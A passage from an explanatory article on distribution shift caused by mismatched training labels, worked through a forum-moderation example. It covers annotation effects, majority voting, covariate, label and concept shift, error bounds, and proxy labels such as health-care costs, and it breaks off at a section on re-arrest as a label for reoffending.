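# Distribution shift when training labels do not match deployment, and the case of moral judgments

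## Training labels and the judgments they stand for

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Textbook examples mostly involve a change in the inputs, such as a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs having to classify cartoons, or a spam filter receiving a new style of spam. The desired answers can also change, even when the inputs are identical, because training labels record how particular people answered particular questions at a particular time, and the model's users may want a different judgment. Moral and rule-based judgments are especially prone to this problem because people disagree about which answer is right.

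### A forum and its rule on respect

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with a label and feeds them to a learning algorithm (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*). The algorithm returns a model that predicts labels for new inputs. Some labels come from records, such as whether a patient died within a year. Others have to come from annotators, people who look at each input and label it.

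Suppose an online forum requires its members to respect one another. Its moderators cannot read every comment, so they want a model to remove the ones that break this rule. Such rules are common. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected the rules of 5,225 of Reddit's separately run forums and found that roughly 72% had one about respect for others. These rules are usually brief. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, includes the examples "Be respectful to other users at all times" and "Users shall behave with courtesy".

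For this forum, the input is the text of a comment and the label is "breaks the rule" or "does not break the rule". The target judgment, which the model is meant to reproduce, is the verdict the forum's moderators would reach if they read the comment carefully. The training label is the one the developer actually attaches to the comment. The training distribution is the mix of comments and labels from which the model learns, and the deployment distribution is the mix of comments and correct verdicts once the forum starts using the model. The deployment context consists of the forum's members, its current rules, the date, and what happens to someone whose comment is removed.

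The developer tests the model by holding back some labelled comments as a test set and comparing the model's predictions with their labels. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 comments, of which the moderators would remove 2,000. If the model removes 1,800 of those and also 400 of the 8,000 acceptable ones, it is right on 9,400 comments, an accuracy of 94%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable comments that it wrongly removes, is 400 out of 8,000, or 5%. The forum needs both figures, since a model that removed nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero and still reach 80% accuracy.

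By Zhang and colleagues' calculation, a test set of 10,000 comments is large enough to put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with about 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the test comments are a random draw from the comments that matter and that their labels are correct, but either assumption may be false. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace a long dispute among statisticians over samples built to match a population on known characteristics, which may still differ from it on others. For example, a developer can match the forum's traffic by topic and length but miss its share of sarcasm. Even a perfect sample of comments can have incorrect labels.

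### From the moderators' judgment to the model

The developer turns the target judgment into a question, annotators answer it, a procedure combines their answers into one label per comment, and the learning algorithm fits the model to the labels. The label can diverge from the target judgment at any of these steps.

The mismatch can begin with the question raters are asked. Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on people's ratings of internet comments, on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. According to Discourse, a maker of forum software that offers a plugin for the service, a toxic comment meant a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make the reader leave the discussion. This definition is close to a forum rule that bans insults but permits angry argument, but it doesn't match exactly, because an angry argument may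 drive readers away and an insult that everyone finds funny may not. Researchers have also used the scores for purposes far removed from the original question. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by their use of Perspective and found 50 that measured online discourse with it, 29 that filtered training text for language models and 61 that evaluated such models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

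Small changes in how a question is presented can change the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators judge the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task. The versions used the same definitions but differed in whether the two questions shared a screen and in which order they came. The share of answers marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across versions, and the share marking one as hate speech from 26.8% to 33.5%. Models trained on each version's answers also differed in their predictions. A model did no better on test labels from its own version than on labels from the others, so a developer who looked only at test scores could easily have missed the effect. Kern and colleagues leave the interpretation open. If each tweet has one true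 label, the layout introduced errors, but if the answers under every version are equally valid, changing the layout changed the concept itself.

Even when annotators are asked the right question, they may be the wrong people to ask. Forums that share the rule "Be civil" enforce it by different unwritten criteria, which Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried to recover from Reddit's removal records. Their models gave the same mild profanity a removal score of 0.51 on the politics forum and 0.84 on the history forum. Models trained on a single forum's removals reached an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.73 for a model trained on many forums pooled together. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of removals that were right.) ChatGPT scored 0.70 when the prompt named the forum and 0.68 when it also included the forum's official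 rules, so the written rules explained little of how moderators differ between forums. Kim and colleagues infer that crowd workers who judge comments by such a rule probably depart from the moderators' criteria too, which is plausible, though they did not measure it.

The same annotator's labels can vary with time and situation. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) notes in its review of labelling that an annotator's idea of what a label means can change over the course of the work. People also lose attention or click the wrong button. In the tweet experiment, tests on one version's offensive-language labels gave worse results when the labels came from annotators' second batch of 50, and the researchers suspected fatigue. Context also differs, since the forum's moderators see a comment inside its thread and know who wrote it, while an annotator often sees only a single line.

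Finally, labels can diverge from judgments when the developer combines the annotators' answers. The usual method is majority vote, which can mislead even when annotators are careful. Suppose the forum removes comments that are both insulting and aimed at another member, and three annotators read one comment. Ana finds it insulting and aimed at a member, Ben finds it aimed at a member but not insulting, and Chloe finds it insulting but aimed at nobody. If the developer takes the majority on each feature and then applies the rule, the comment is removed, because each feature has two votes. If the developer instead asks each annotator whether to remove the comment and takes the majority verdict, it stays, two to one. Experiments have found that the choice between asking about features and asking for verdicts has larger effects than this example shows.

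Majority vote can also fail when one class is rare. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out when majority vote is as good as the best possible way of combining answers. With two classes, and annotators who all have the same error rate on both, this holds only if each class's share of the cases is larger than the error rate. Suppose that 5% of the forum's comments break the rule and that annotators misjudge 10% of comments of either kind. Out of 10,000 comments with three annotators each, about 378 would get exactly two votes for removal. About 257 of those would be acceptable, so a two-to-one vote for removal would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

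### Label noise and systematic mismatch

Label noise means random labelling errors. A systematic mismatch is a consistent difference between the labels and the target judgment. The two can look alike in a spreadsheet, but paying for more labels of the same kind helps average out only the random errors.

In the forum example, 2,000 of 10,000 comments break the rule. Suppose each annotator applies the moderators' standard but errs on 10% of comments, at random and independently of the others. A single annotator then produces about 1,000 wrong labels. With three annotators, the majority is right when at least two are right, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so about 280 labels are wrong. Purificato and colleagues give the general formula, which sums the probabilities of all outcomes in which more than half of the annotators are right. For nine annotators, it gives about nine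 wrong labels in 10,000.

Now suppose the annotators hold a stricter standard than the moderators and count sarcastic remarks as disrespect, which the moderators do not. Suppose also that 800 of the 8,000 acceptable comments are sarcastic. Each annotator still errs at random on 10% of comments by their own standard, so on a sarcastic comment each gives the moderators' verdict only one time in ten.

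| Annotators per comment | Wrong labels in 10,000, random error only | Wrong labels in 10,000, random error and a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,640 |
| 3 | 280 | 1,035 |
| 9 | 9 | 807 |
| No limit | 0 | 800 |

Adding annotators removes random slips but makes the labels on sarcastic comments worse, because a single annotator gets a tenth of them right by accident, while a majority vote of nine gets almost none right. A larger training set also lets the model average out random slips across similar comments, but the added sarcastic comments have the same wrong label. A model that learned these labels perfectly would remove 2,800 comments instead of 2,000. Measured against the moderators' verdicts, its accuracy would be 92% and its false-positive rate 10%. On a test set that the same annotators had labelled without slips, it would score 100%, and a larger test set would only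 make that figure more precise.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to write this down. They borrow from survey research and psychology the idea that an observed answer is a true value plus error, and they split the error into parts:

answer = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true value for the comment, β is the error that comes from the comment's own difficulty or ambiguity, ρ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as strictness, and σ is a passing disturbance, such as tiredness. Their sum is a position on an underlying scale, such as how disrespectful the comment seems, and the label depends on that position. Averaging over many annotators shrinks σ towards zero as long as the disturbances are unrelated. If the pool is stricter overall than the forum, the average of ρ stays above zero and remains in the label however large the pool grows.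 β also remains, because an ambiguous comment pushes everyone the same way.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes that voters make independent errors and that each has the same chance, greater than half, of being right. Under these conditions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why real groups rarely meet them. Voters who never speak to each other still share evidence, language and concepts, which make them err together. People who are competent overall can also be wrong more often than right on a particular type of case. The stricter annotators are an example, since each agrees with the moderators on about 84% of all comments but on 10% of the sarcastic ones.

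Simulations confirm that majority voting depends heavily on voters being better than chance. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) studied how closely combined labels reproduce the true gap between two groups' shares of positive cases. When most annotators were reliable, the gap in the majority-vote labels converged on the true gap as the crowd grew, although crowds of fewer than 15 exaggerated it. When most were unreliable, it did not converge, however large the crowd.

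Agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, and the same holds when a language model does the annotating. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment three times under each of 12 task designs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when the same model repeated the same task, 0.76 when the task design changed, and 0.54 when models were compared with the majority of human annotators. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. Running one combination three times would have produced similar labels each time without revealing that range.

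### When people dispute the target

All the error counts above rely on the stipulation that the moderators' verdict is correct. For many tasks, evidence outside the labels supports such a stipulation. When radiologists disagree about a scan, for example, a biopsy can show who was right. Moral judgments are a hard case because people can agree on every fact about what someone said or did and still disagree about which judgment is correct.

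Chew and colleagues allow for this by letting the true value differ between annotators. In one of their illustrations, one person consistently marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive and another consistently does not, and each stands by the answer on later review, so neither answer is a slip. Condorcet's theorem applies to such a case only if one of the two answers is correct independently of the vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reliance on such facts the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. Calling the forum's 800 labels wrong depends on the same kind of commitment. An annotator who thinks sarcasm is disrespectful would say that the labels are right and that the moderators were too lenient in those 800 cases.

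## Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The forum's model has learned different verdicts on sarcasm from the ones its moderators want, whoever is right. Researchers classify such differences between training and deployment by which part of the data changes. The type of shift matters because developers can handle only some shifts without collecting new labels.

### Definitions

Let X stand for an input, here the text of a comment, and Y for its label. P(X) is then the mix of comments, and P(Y) is the share of comments in each class. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given comment, and P(X|Y) is the mix of comments within a given class. There are two equivalent ways to write the distribution of comments and labels together:

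P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three shifts by which of these factors change and which stay fixed.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the forum opens a video game section, and comments about games rise from 5% to 30% of the total, while the moderators judge each comment as before. The model may do worse because few of its training examples contained gaming slang, but its training labels are still correct.

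In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a group of trolls joins the forum, and the share of comments that break the rule rises from 20% to 40%, but violations and acceptable comments each look the same as before.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, the moderators decide that sarcasm is disrespectful and now remove a comment they would have left up a month ago, even though the text is identical. Some definitions, such as the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), also require P(X) to stay fixed. In practice, the mix of comments and the verdicts on them often change together.

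Label shift also changes P(Y|X) whenever the text alone does not settle the verdict. Suppose the word "genius" appears in 10% of the comments that break the rule and in 5% of the others. When 20% of all comments break the rule, a comment with that word has a 33% chance of being a violation. After the trolls arrive and the share reaches 40%, the chance is 57%. A developer who knows the new class frequencies can calculate the new probability with Bayes' rule, but no such calculation exists for a change in the moderators' standard.

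A mismatch between training labels and the target judgment is a concept shift. In training, P(Y|X) describes the annotators' labels, and in deployment it describes the moderators' verdicts. If the stricter annotators apply their own standard without error, the probability of the label "breaks the rule" for a sarcastic comment is 1 in training and 0 in deployment, even when the comments are the same in both. This shift is present from the model's first day of use, although the word "shift" suggests a change over time.

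Label noise also changes P(Y|X), but when random errors affect 10% of comments, the correct label is still more probable for each comment. The annotators' stricter standard does more harm because it changes which label is more probable.

The terms vary between fields. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, and mentions that others call this concept shift. The review includes disagreements between annotators, changes over time and changes of subject in this category. One of its examples is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The term can also have a looser sense in comparisons of factual and normative labels. A developer computes factual labels from annotators' answers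 about features, while annotators give normative labels directly as verdicts. In these comparisons, "label shift" can mean any difference between two sets of labels for the same items.

Hupkes and colleagues also observe that language researchers usually treat contradictory labels as an obstacle to remove, and seldom test models on them directly because it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. The forum's developer avoids this difficulty only by defining the moderators' verdict as the target.

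### How much error a mismatch can cause

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied when a classifier that learned from one distribution will perform well on another. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, later derived a limit on the error in deployment that has a separate term for concept shift. In words, it is:

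target error ≤ training-label error + distance between the input distributions + average disagreement between the two labelling functions

A labelling function assigns a label to every input. The annotators' labels define one such function, and the moderators' verdicts define another. Target error is the share of deployment comments on which the model's label differs from the moderators' verdict. Training-label error is the share of comments from the training distribution on which the model's label differs from the annotators' label.

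Suppose first that the mix of comments is the same in training and deployment, so the distance is zero. Suppose also that the labels differ from the moderators' verdicts on 150 of 1,000 comments. A model that fits its labels perfectly is wrong on exactly those 150, so its target error is 15%.

A model that differs from the annotators' labels on 50 comments has a training-label error of 5%. If all 50 are among the 150 disputed comments, the model matches the moderators on those 50, since there are only two possible verdicts. It is then wrong on the other 100 disputed comments, a target error of 10%. If all 50 are among the undisputed comments, it is wrong on 200, or 20%. If the 50 are spread evenly across all comments, the target error is about 18.5%. A test on the annotators' labels gives 95% accuracy in all three cases.

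Fitting the training labels more closely can therefore make the model worse at the target task. A developer who reduces the training-label error from 5% to zero may raise the target error from 10% to 15%, even though the test score improves.

The distance term matters when the mix of comments also changes. Zhao and colleagues calculate it as the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any region of the input space that the available models can pick out. If the models can pick out any region, this is the total variation distance, which *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses in a similar bound. When comments about games rise from 5% to 30% and nothing else about the mix changes, the distance is 0.25. For the model with 5% training-label error and an average disagreement of 15%, the bound is then 5% + 25% + 15% = 45%. The actual error may be far lower, because the bound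 allows for the model being wrong on all the additional gaming comments.

### When the two input ranges do not overlap

The disagreement term requires both labelling functions to have a value for the same comment. Suppose the developer trains the model on an English-language forum and uses it on a Spanish-language one. Nothing in the training data or deployment determines how the annotators would have labelled the Spanish comments or how the Spanish forum's moderators would have judged the English ones. One can therefore make the average disagreement as small or as large as one likes by choosing the missing labels.

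Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the term is arbitrary under these conditions, which makes the bound loose and impossible to estimate. They fix this by comparing labels at neighbouring inputs. They match training inputs with deployment inputs by optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, where longer moves are penalised more. An added entropy term makes the best matching unique. The total penalty of this matching measures the covariate shift, and the average difference between the labels of matched inputs measures the concept shift.

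Their bound multiplies each of the two measures by a Lipschitz constant and adds the results to the training error. The constants limit how sharply the model's output changes with the input, and how sharply the penalty for an error changes with the output and the label. If the two input distributions are the same, each input has one fixed label, and the entropy term is zero, then the new measure of concept shift equals the old average disagreement, so the 15% in the forum example would remain 15%.

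To estimate the two shifts, a developer needs labelled samples from both training and deployment, so the moderators still have to judge a sample of comments. The developer also needs a measure of distance between inputs. The bound requires the Lipschitz constants as well, which are manageable for small networks and for the last layer of a large one, but hard to determine for a whole transformer, the type of network used in current language models. An English comment and its nearest Spanish neighbour may have different labels because the comments themselves differ, even if both forums apply the same standard, and the estimate counts that difference as concept shift. Randomness in the labels can also inflate the estimate, although Chen and Xia prove a limit on how much.

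Chen and Xia tested the method on a contest task, predicting the temperatures at which enzymes lose their stability. They trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and applied it to 120 others. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors and varied with them from family to family. Chen and Xia attribute the contest's difficulty to large concept shifts between families. When the task was to recognise objects across different image styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

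### Why unlabelled deployment data are not enough

Comments from the live forum are easy to collect, but the moderators' verdicts on them are harder to get. A developer would therefore like to correct the model, or at least estimate its accuracy, using only unlabelled comments. No method can do either without further assumptions.

1. The method receives labelled training comments and unlabelled deployment comments, and nothing else.
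2. Two forums could have identical deployment comments and different right answers. In Forum A the moderators accept sarcasm, and in Forum B they remove it.
3. What a method returns depends only on the data it receives, apart from random choices that have nothing to do with either forum.

The method therefore returns the same model and the same accuracy estimate for both forums. Any verdict on a sarcastic comment is wrong in one of them. If 8% of comments are sarcastic, the model's error rates in the two forums add up to at least 8%, so the error rate is at least 4% in one forum. Collecting more training labels of the same kind, or more unlabelled comments, does not help, because these are the same for both forums. The shared accuracy estimate can also be wrong. A model that reproduces the strict labels perfectly is 92% accurate in Forum A and 100% accurate in Forum B, so an estimate of 96%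 is four points off in each.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that even someone who knows the full labelled training distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if that knowledge and the assumptions together leave just one possible P(Y|X) there. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the deployment data.

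Two familiar assumptions meet this condition. Under pure covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same if every kind of deployment comment also occurs in training. Under pure label shift, the developer can work out the new class frequencies from the new mix of comments, and P(Y|X) from those. Under either assumption, the developer can estimate accuracy by weighting some training examples more than others. But the weights differ, and the developer cannot tell from the data which assumption is true.

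Garg and colleagues demonstrate this with two bell curves, and the forum is a simpler case. Suppose a certain phrase appears in half of the 2,000 training comments that break the rule and in a tenth of the 8,000 that do not. A crude model that removes every comment with the phrase is wrong on 18% of the training comments. In deployment, the share of comments with the phrase rises from 18% to 30%.

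The unlabelled comments are consistent with either a covariate shift or a label shift. If it is a covariate shift, people use the phrase more, but it is as good a sign of a violation as before, and the model's error rate is about 22%. If it is a label shift, violations must have risen from 20% to 50% of all comments to produce so many uses of the phrase, and the error rate is 30%.

Learning from finite samples takes more than the covariate-shift assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers two further conditions, that the training and deployment input distributions are similar and that some available classifier has low error on both. It proves that covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions does not guarantee success. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) analyses settings where, even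 under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled.

Neither covariate shift nor label shift can be assumed in the sarcasm case. Covariate shift would require the annotators' labels to agree with the moderators' verdicts, which is in doubt. Label shift fails because the mix of comments in the violation class changes. Sarcastic comments make up 800 of the 2,800 violations under the annotators' standard but none of the 2,000 under the moderators'.

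A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single figure. If the developer has good reason to think that labels and verdicts differ on at most 3% of comments, and the mix of comments is unchanged, the target error is within three percentage points of the training-label error. The developer could instead give up the first premise and ask the moderators for verdicts. If Forums A and B were the only possibilities, one verdict on a sarcastic comment would show which forum it was.

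### Missing context

Concept shift can also arise because the input omits something the verdict depends on, even if no one changes their mind or disagrees.

Take a comment that reads "I know where you live". Suppose the moderators treat it as a violation in 90% of personal disputes and in 5% of gaming chats, where players say such things about each other's bases. Among the training comments with these words, 80% come from personal disputes and 20% from gaming chats. The right violation rate for the words alone is:

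0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

The forum's gaming section then grows, and the personal share falls to 20%:

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Comments with identical wording are now violations in 22% of cases, down from 73%, although the moderators would judge each case as before. A model that receives only the text has to give the same answer each time. If it learned to remove the comment, it was right in 73% of the training cases and is right in 22% of the new ones.

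If the input also includes the section of the forum in which the comment appeared, the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The violation rate for these words is 90% in a personal dispute and 5% in a gaming chat, both before and after the change, so only the mix of inputs has changed. A model that removes the comment in personal disputes and leaves it up in gaming chats is right 91% of the time in training and 94% afterwards. Hupkes and colleagues describe the same remedy for "it doesn't run", where an indicator of the product type makes the meaning clear.

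*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses the general case of a hidden variable whose frequency changes. This produces a covariate shift if the variable affects the label only through the inputs, and a label shift if it affects the inputs only through the label. If it affects both directly, as the type of conversation affects both what people write and what the moderators allow, all the shifts can occur at once. Namkoong's slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, give an example outside moderation. A model that predicts income from Californian census data does poorly in Puerto Rico without information on the languages people speak, and better with it.

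Removing context has the opposite effect. A common approach to distribution shift transforms the inputs so that training and deployment look alike to the model. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which this creates a concept shift. Their training inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, labeled 1 if above −0.5. Their deployment inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, labeled 1 if below 1.5. A single rule, "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is right for both.

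If the developer now adds one to each training input and subtracts one from each deployment input, both sets run from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of that range in training and the lower half in deployment. Each input therefore has opposite labels in the two sets, so a model with 5% error in training has 95% error in deployment. The forum's developer would risk a similar failure by deleting every sign of whether a comment came from a dispute or a game.

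Adding context to the input helps only if someone recorded the context, the training data cover each context well enough, and the context explains why the verdicts differ. When annotators and moderators see the same thread and still disagree about sarcasm, the missing variable is who is judging. A developer could add that to the input too, but the model could learn how moderators judge only from comments that moderators had judged.

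### How often concept shift is to blame

The most direct evidence comes from tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded facts such as age, occupation and place of birth. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five such datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained 22 types of model on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) to divide each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in P(Y|X).

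In 169 pairs of training and deployment data, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to concept shift in 80% of these pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that concept shift explains over half of the fall in 87.2% of them. Both figures cover only pairs with large falls in accuracy, so they are weak evidence of how common concept shift is among all changes of setting. In five widely used datasets, a model trained on the largest demographic group did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group, which suggests little concept shift between the two groups.

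The study also tested a regularity called accuracy on the line. Researchers take many models and plot each one's accuracy on data like the training data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts in computer vision the points lie close to a straight line, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains, so a developer can predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its ordinary test score. The statistic R² measures how well a line fits, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Liu and colleagues report these results for seven pairs:

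| Task | Training → deployment | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
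| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits well in the two cases with little or no concept shift and poorly in most of the others. The researchers constructed the last case by changing the mix of ages within California, because they found few natural examples dominated by covariate shift. But the share of concept shift alone does not determine the fit. The taxi data have the highest share and a moderate R², while the accident data have a lower share and almost no linear relation.

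The breakdown matters to anyone who chooses between models by test score, because the model with the higher score can be the worse moderator, as in the example of the 150 disputed comments.

Robust training did not solve the problem. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, trains a model to do well on the worst case within a chosen set of distributions rather than on average. Its results in WhyShift varied greatly with its settings, and methods designed for fairness or for unequal class sizes did about as well as the ordinary model they were built on. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last updated in 2025), a revised version of the study, extends the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was again the most common type, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings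 mattered more than the set of distributions a robust method optimised over.

The revision comes from the same team, so it is not independent confirmation, but other work on tabular data supports parts of the result. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea that a model should use only features that cause the outcome, since causal relations ought to be stable. Across 16 datasets, models that used all available features did better both on familiar data and in new domains. Reddy and colleagues also report that ordinary training rivals specialised methods, and they attribute this to hidden variables, which they found to be common in tabular benchmarks.

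*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a more even division, classing four of eight tabular tasks as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. This is weak evidence against the WhyShift result, because the classification is based on summary statistics for features, labels and accuracy, and does not compare labels for similar inputs. Accuracy rose after the shift in six of the eight tasks.

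None of these studies measures how often concept shift affects comment moderation. Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shift to be less likely in language than in tabular data, unless the labels are very noisy, because a text usually contains most of what is needed to label it. That is reasonable for a task such as identifying an article's topic, but less convincing for applying a rule about respect, because moderators also rely on the thread and on unwritten criteria that are not in the comment itself.

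## Labels that record a stand-in for the intended quantity

The forum's annotators at least answered a question about respect. A developer who cannot afford annotators might instead use something the forum already records, such as whether any member reported a comment. Reports often coincide with violations, but members also report opinions they dislike and leave their friends' insults unreported. A report used this way is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the intended one. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write the intended quantity as Y* and the recorded one as Y. Their examples include the cost of care as a proxy for medical need and a supervisor's review as a proxy for job performance.

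A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies this idea from psychology to predictive models and proposes a statistical test for one part of it. One of its examples is a British government algorithm for finding welfare fraud. The label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which could be an honest mistake. Investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with claimants' age and disability.

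Like the annotators' stricter standard, a proxy label causes a concept shift from the model's first day, even if the comments and the members' habits never change. Suppose members report 2,000 of every 10,000 comments, 1,500 of these break the rule, and another 500 violations go unreported. A model that predicts reports perfectly is wrong about whether 1,000 of the comments break the rule, yet it scores 100% on any test set that uses reports as labels. Comparing this month's reports with last month's would not reveal the problem either.

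### Health-care costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case comes from American health care, where health systems use software to find the patients with complex conditions who most need dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, with access to its scores, its inputs, its training label and the patients' later health records.

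The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm's label was cost, and the two groups' later costs were similar both at the median score ($5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients) and in the top 5% of scores. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

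This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, such as transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves understated Black patients' needs.

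To see what this meant for the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model knows in advance, so it measures the size of the gap and does not predict what a better label would achieve. For that, the team trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest:

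| Training label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on the outcomes it had not been trained to predict, so a developer checking overall accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors also corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score band.

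The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build on this in a future version of the algorithm. The researchers were also offering free help with other health-care algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

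Later work has used the case to test simpler remedies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that used a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, to identify the least biased of the three labels. It can only choose among outcomes already recorded. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept cost as the label and removed inputs instead. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, they trained one model on everything available and another on current health alone, without past costs or demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs, but here they led the model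 to favour patients who spend a lot over patients who are ill.

### Re-arrest in place of reoffending

Over 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores in pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). A judge wants to know whether a defendant would commit another crime if released, but the usual training label records whether the police arrested similar people again.

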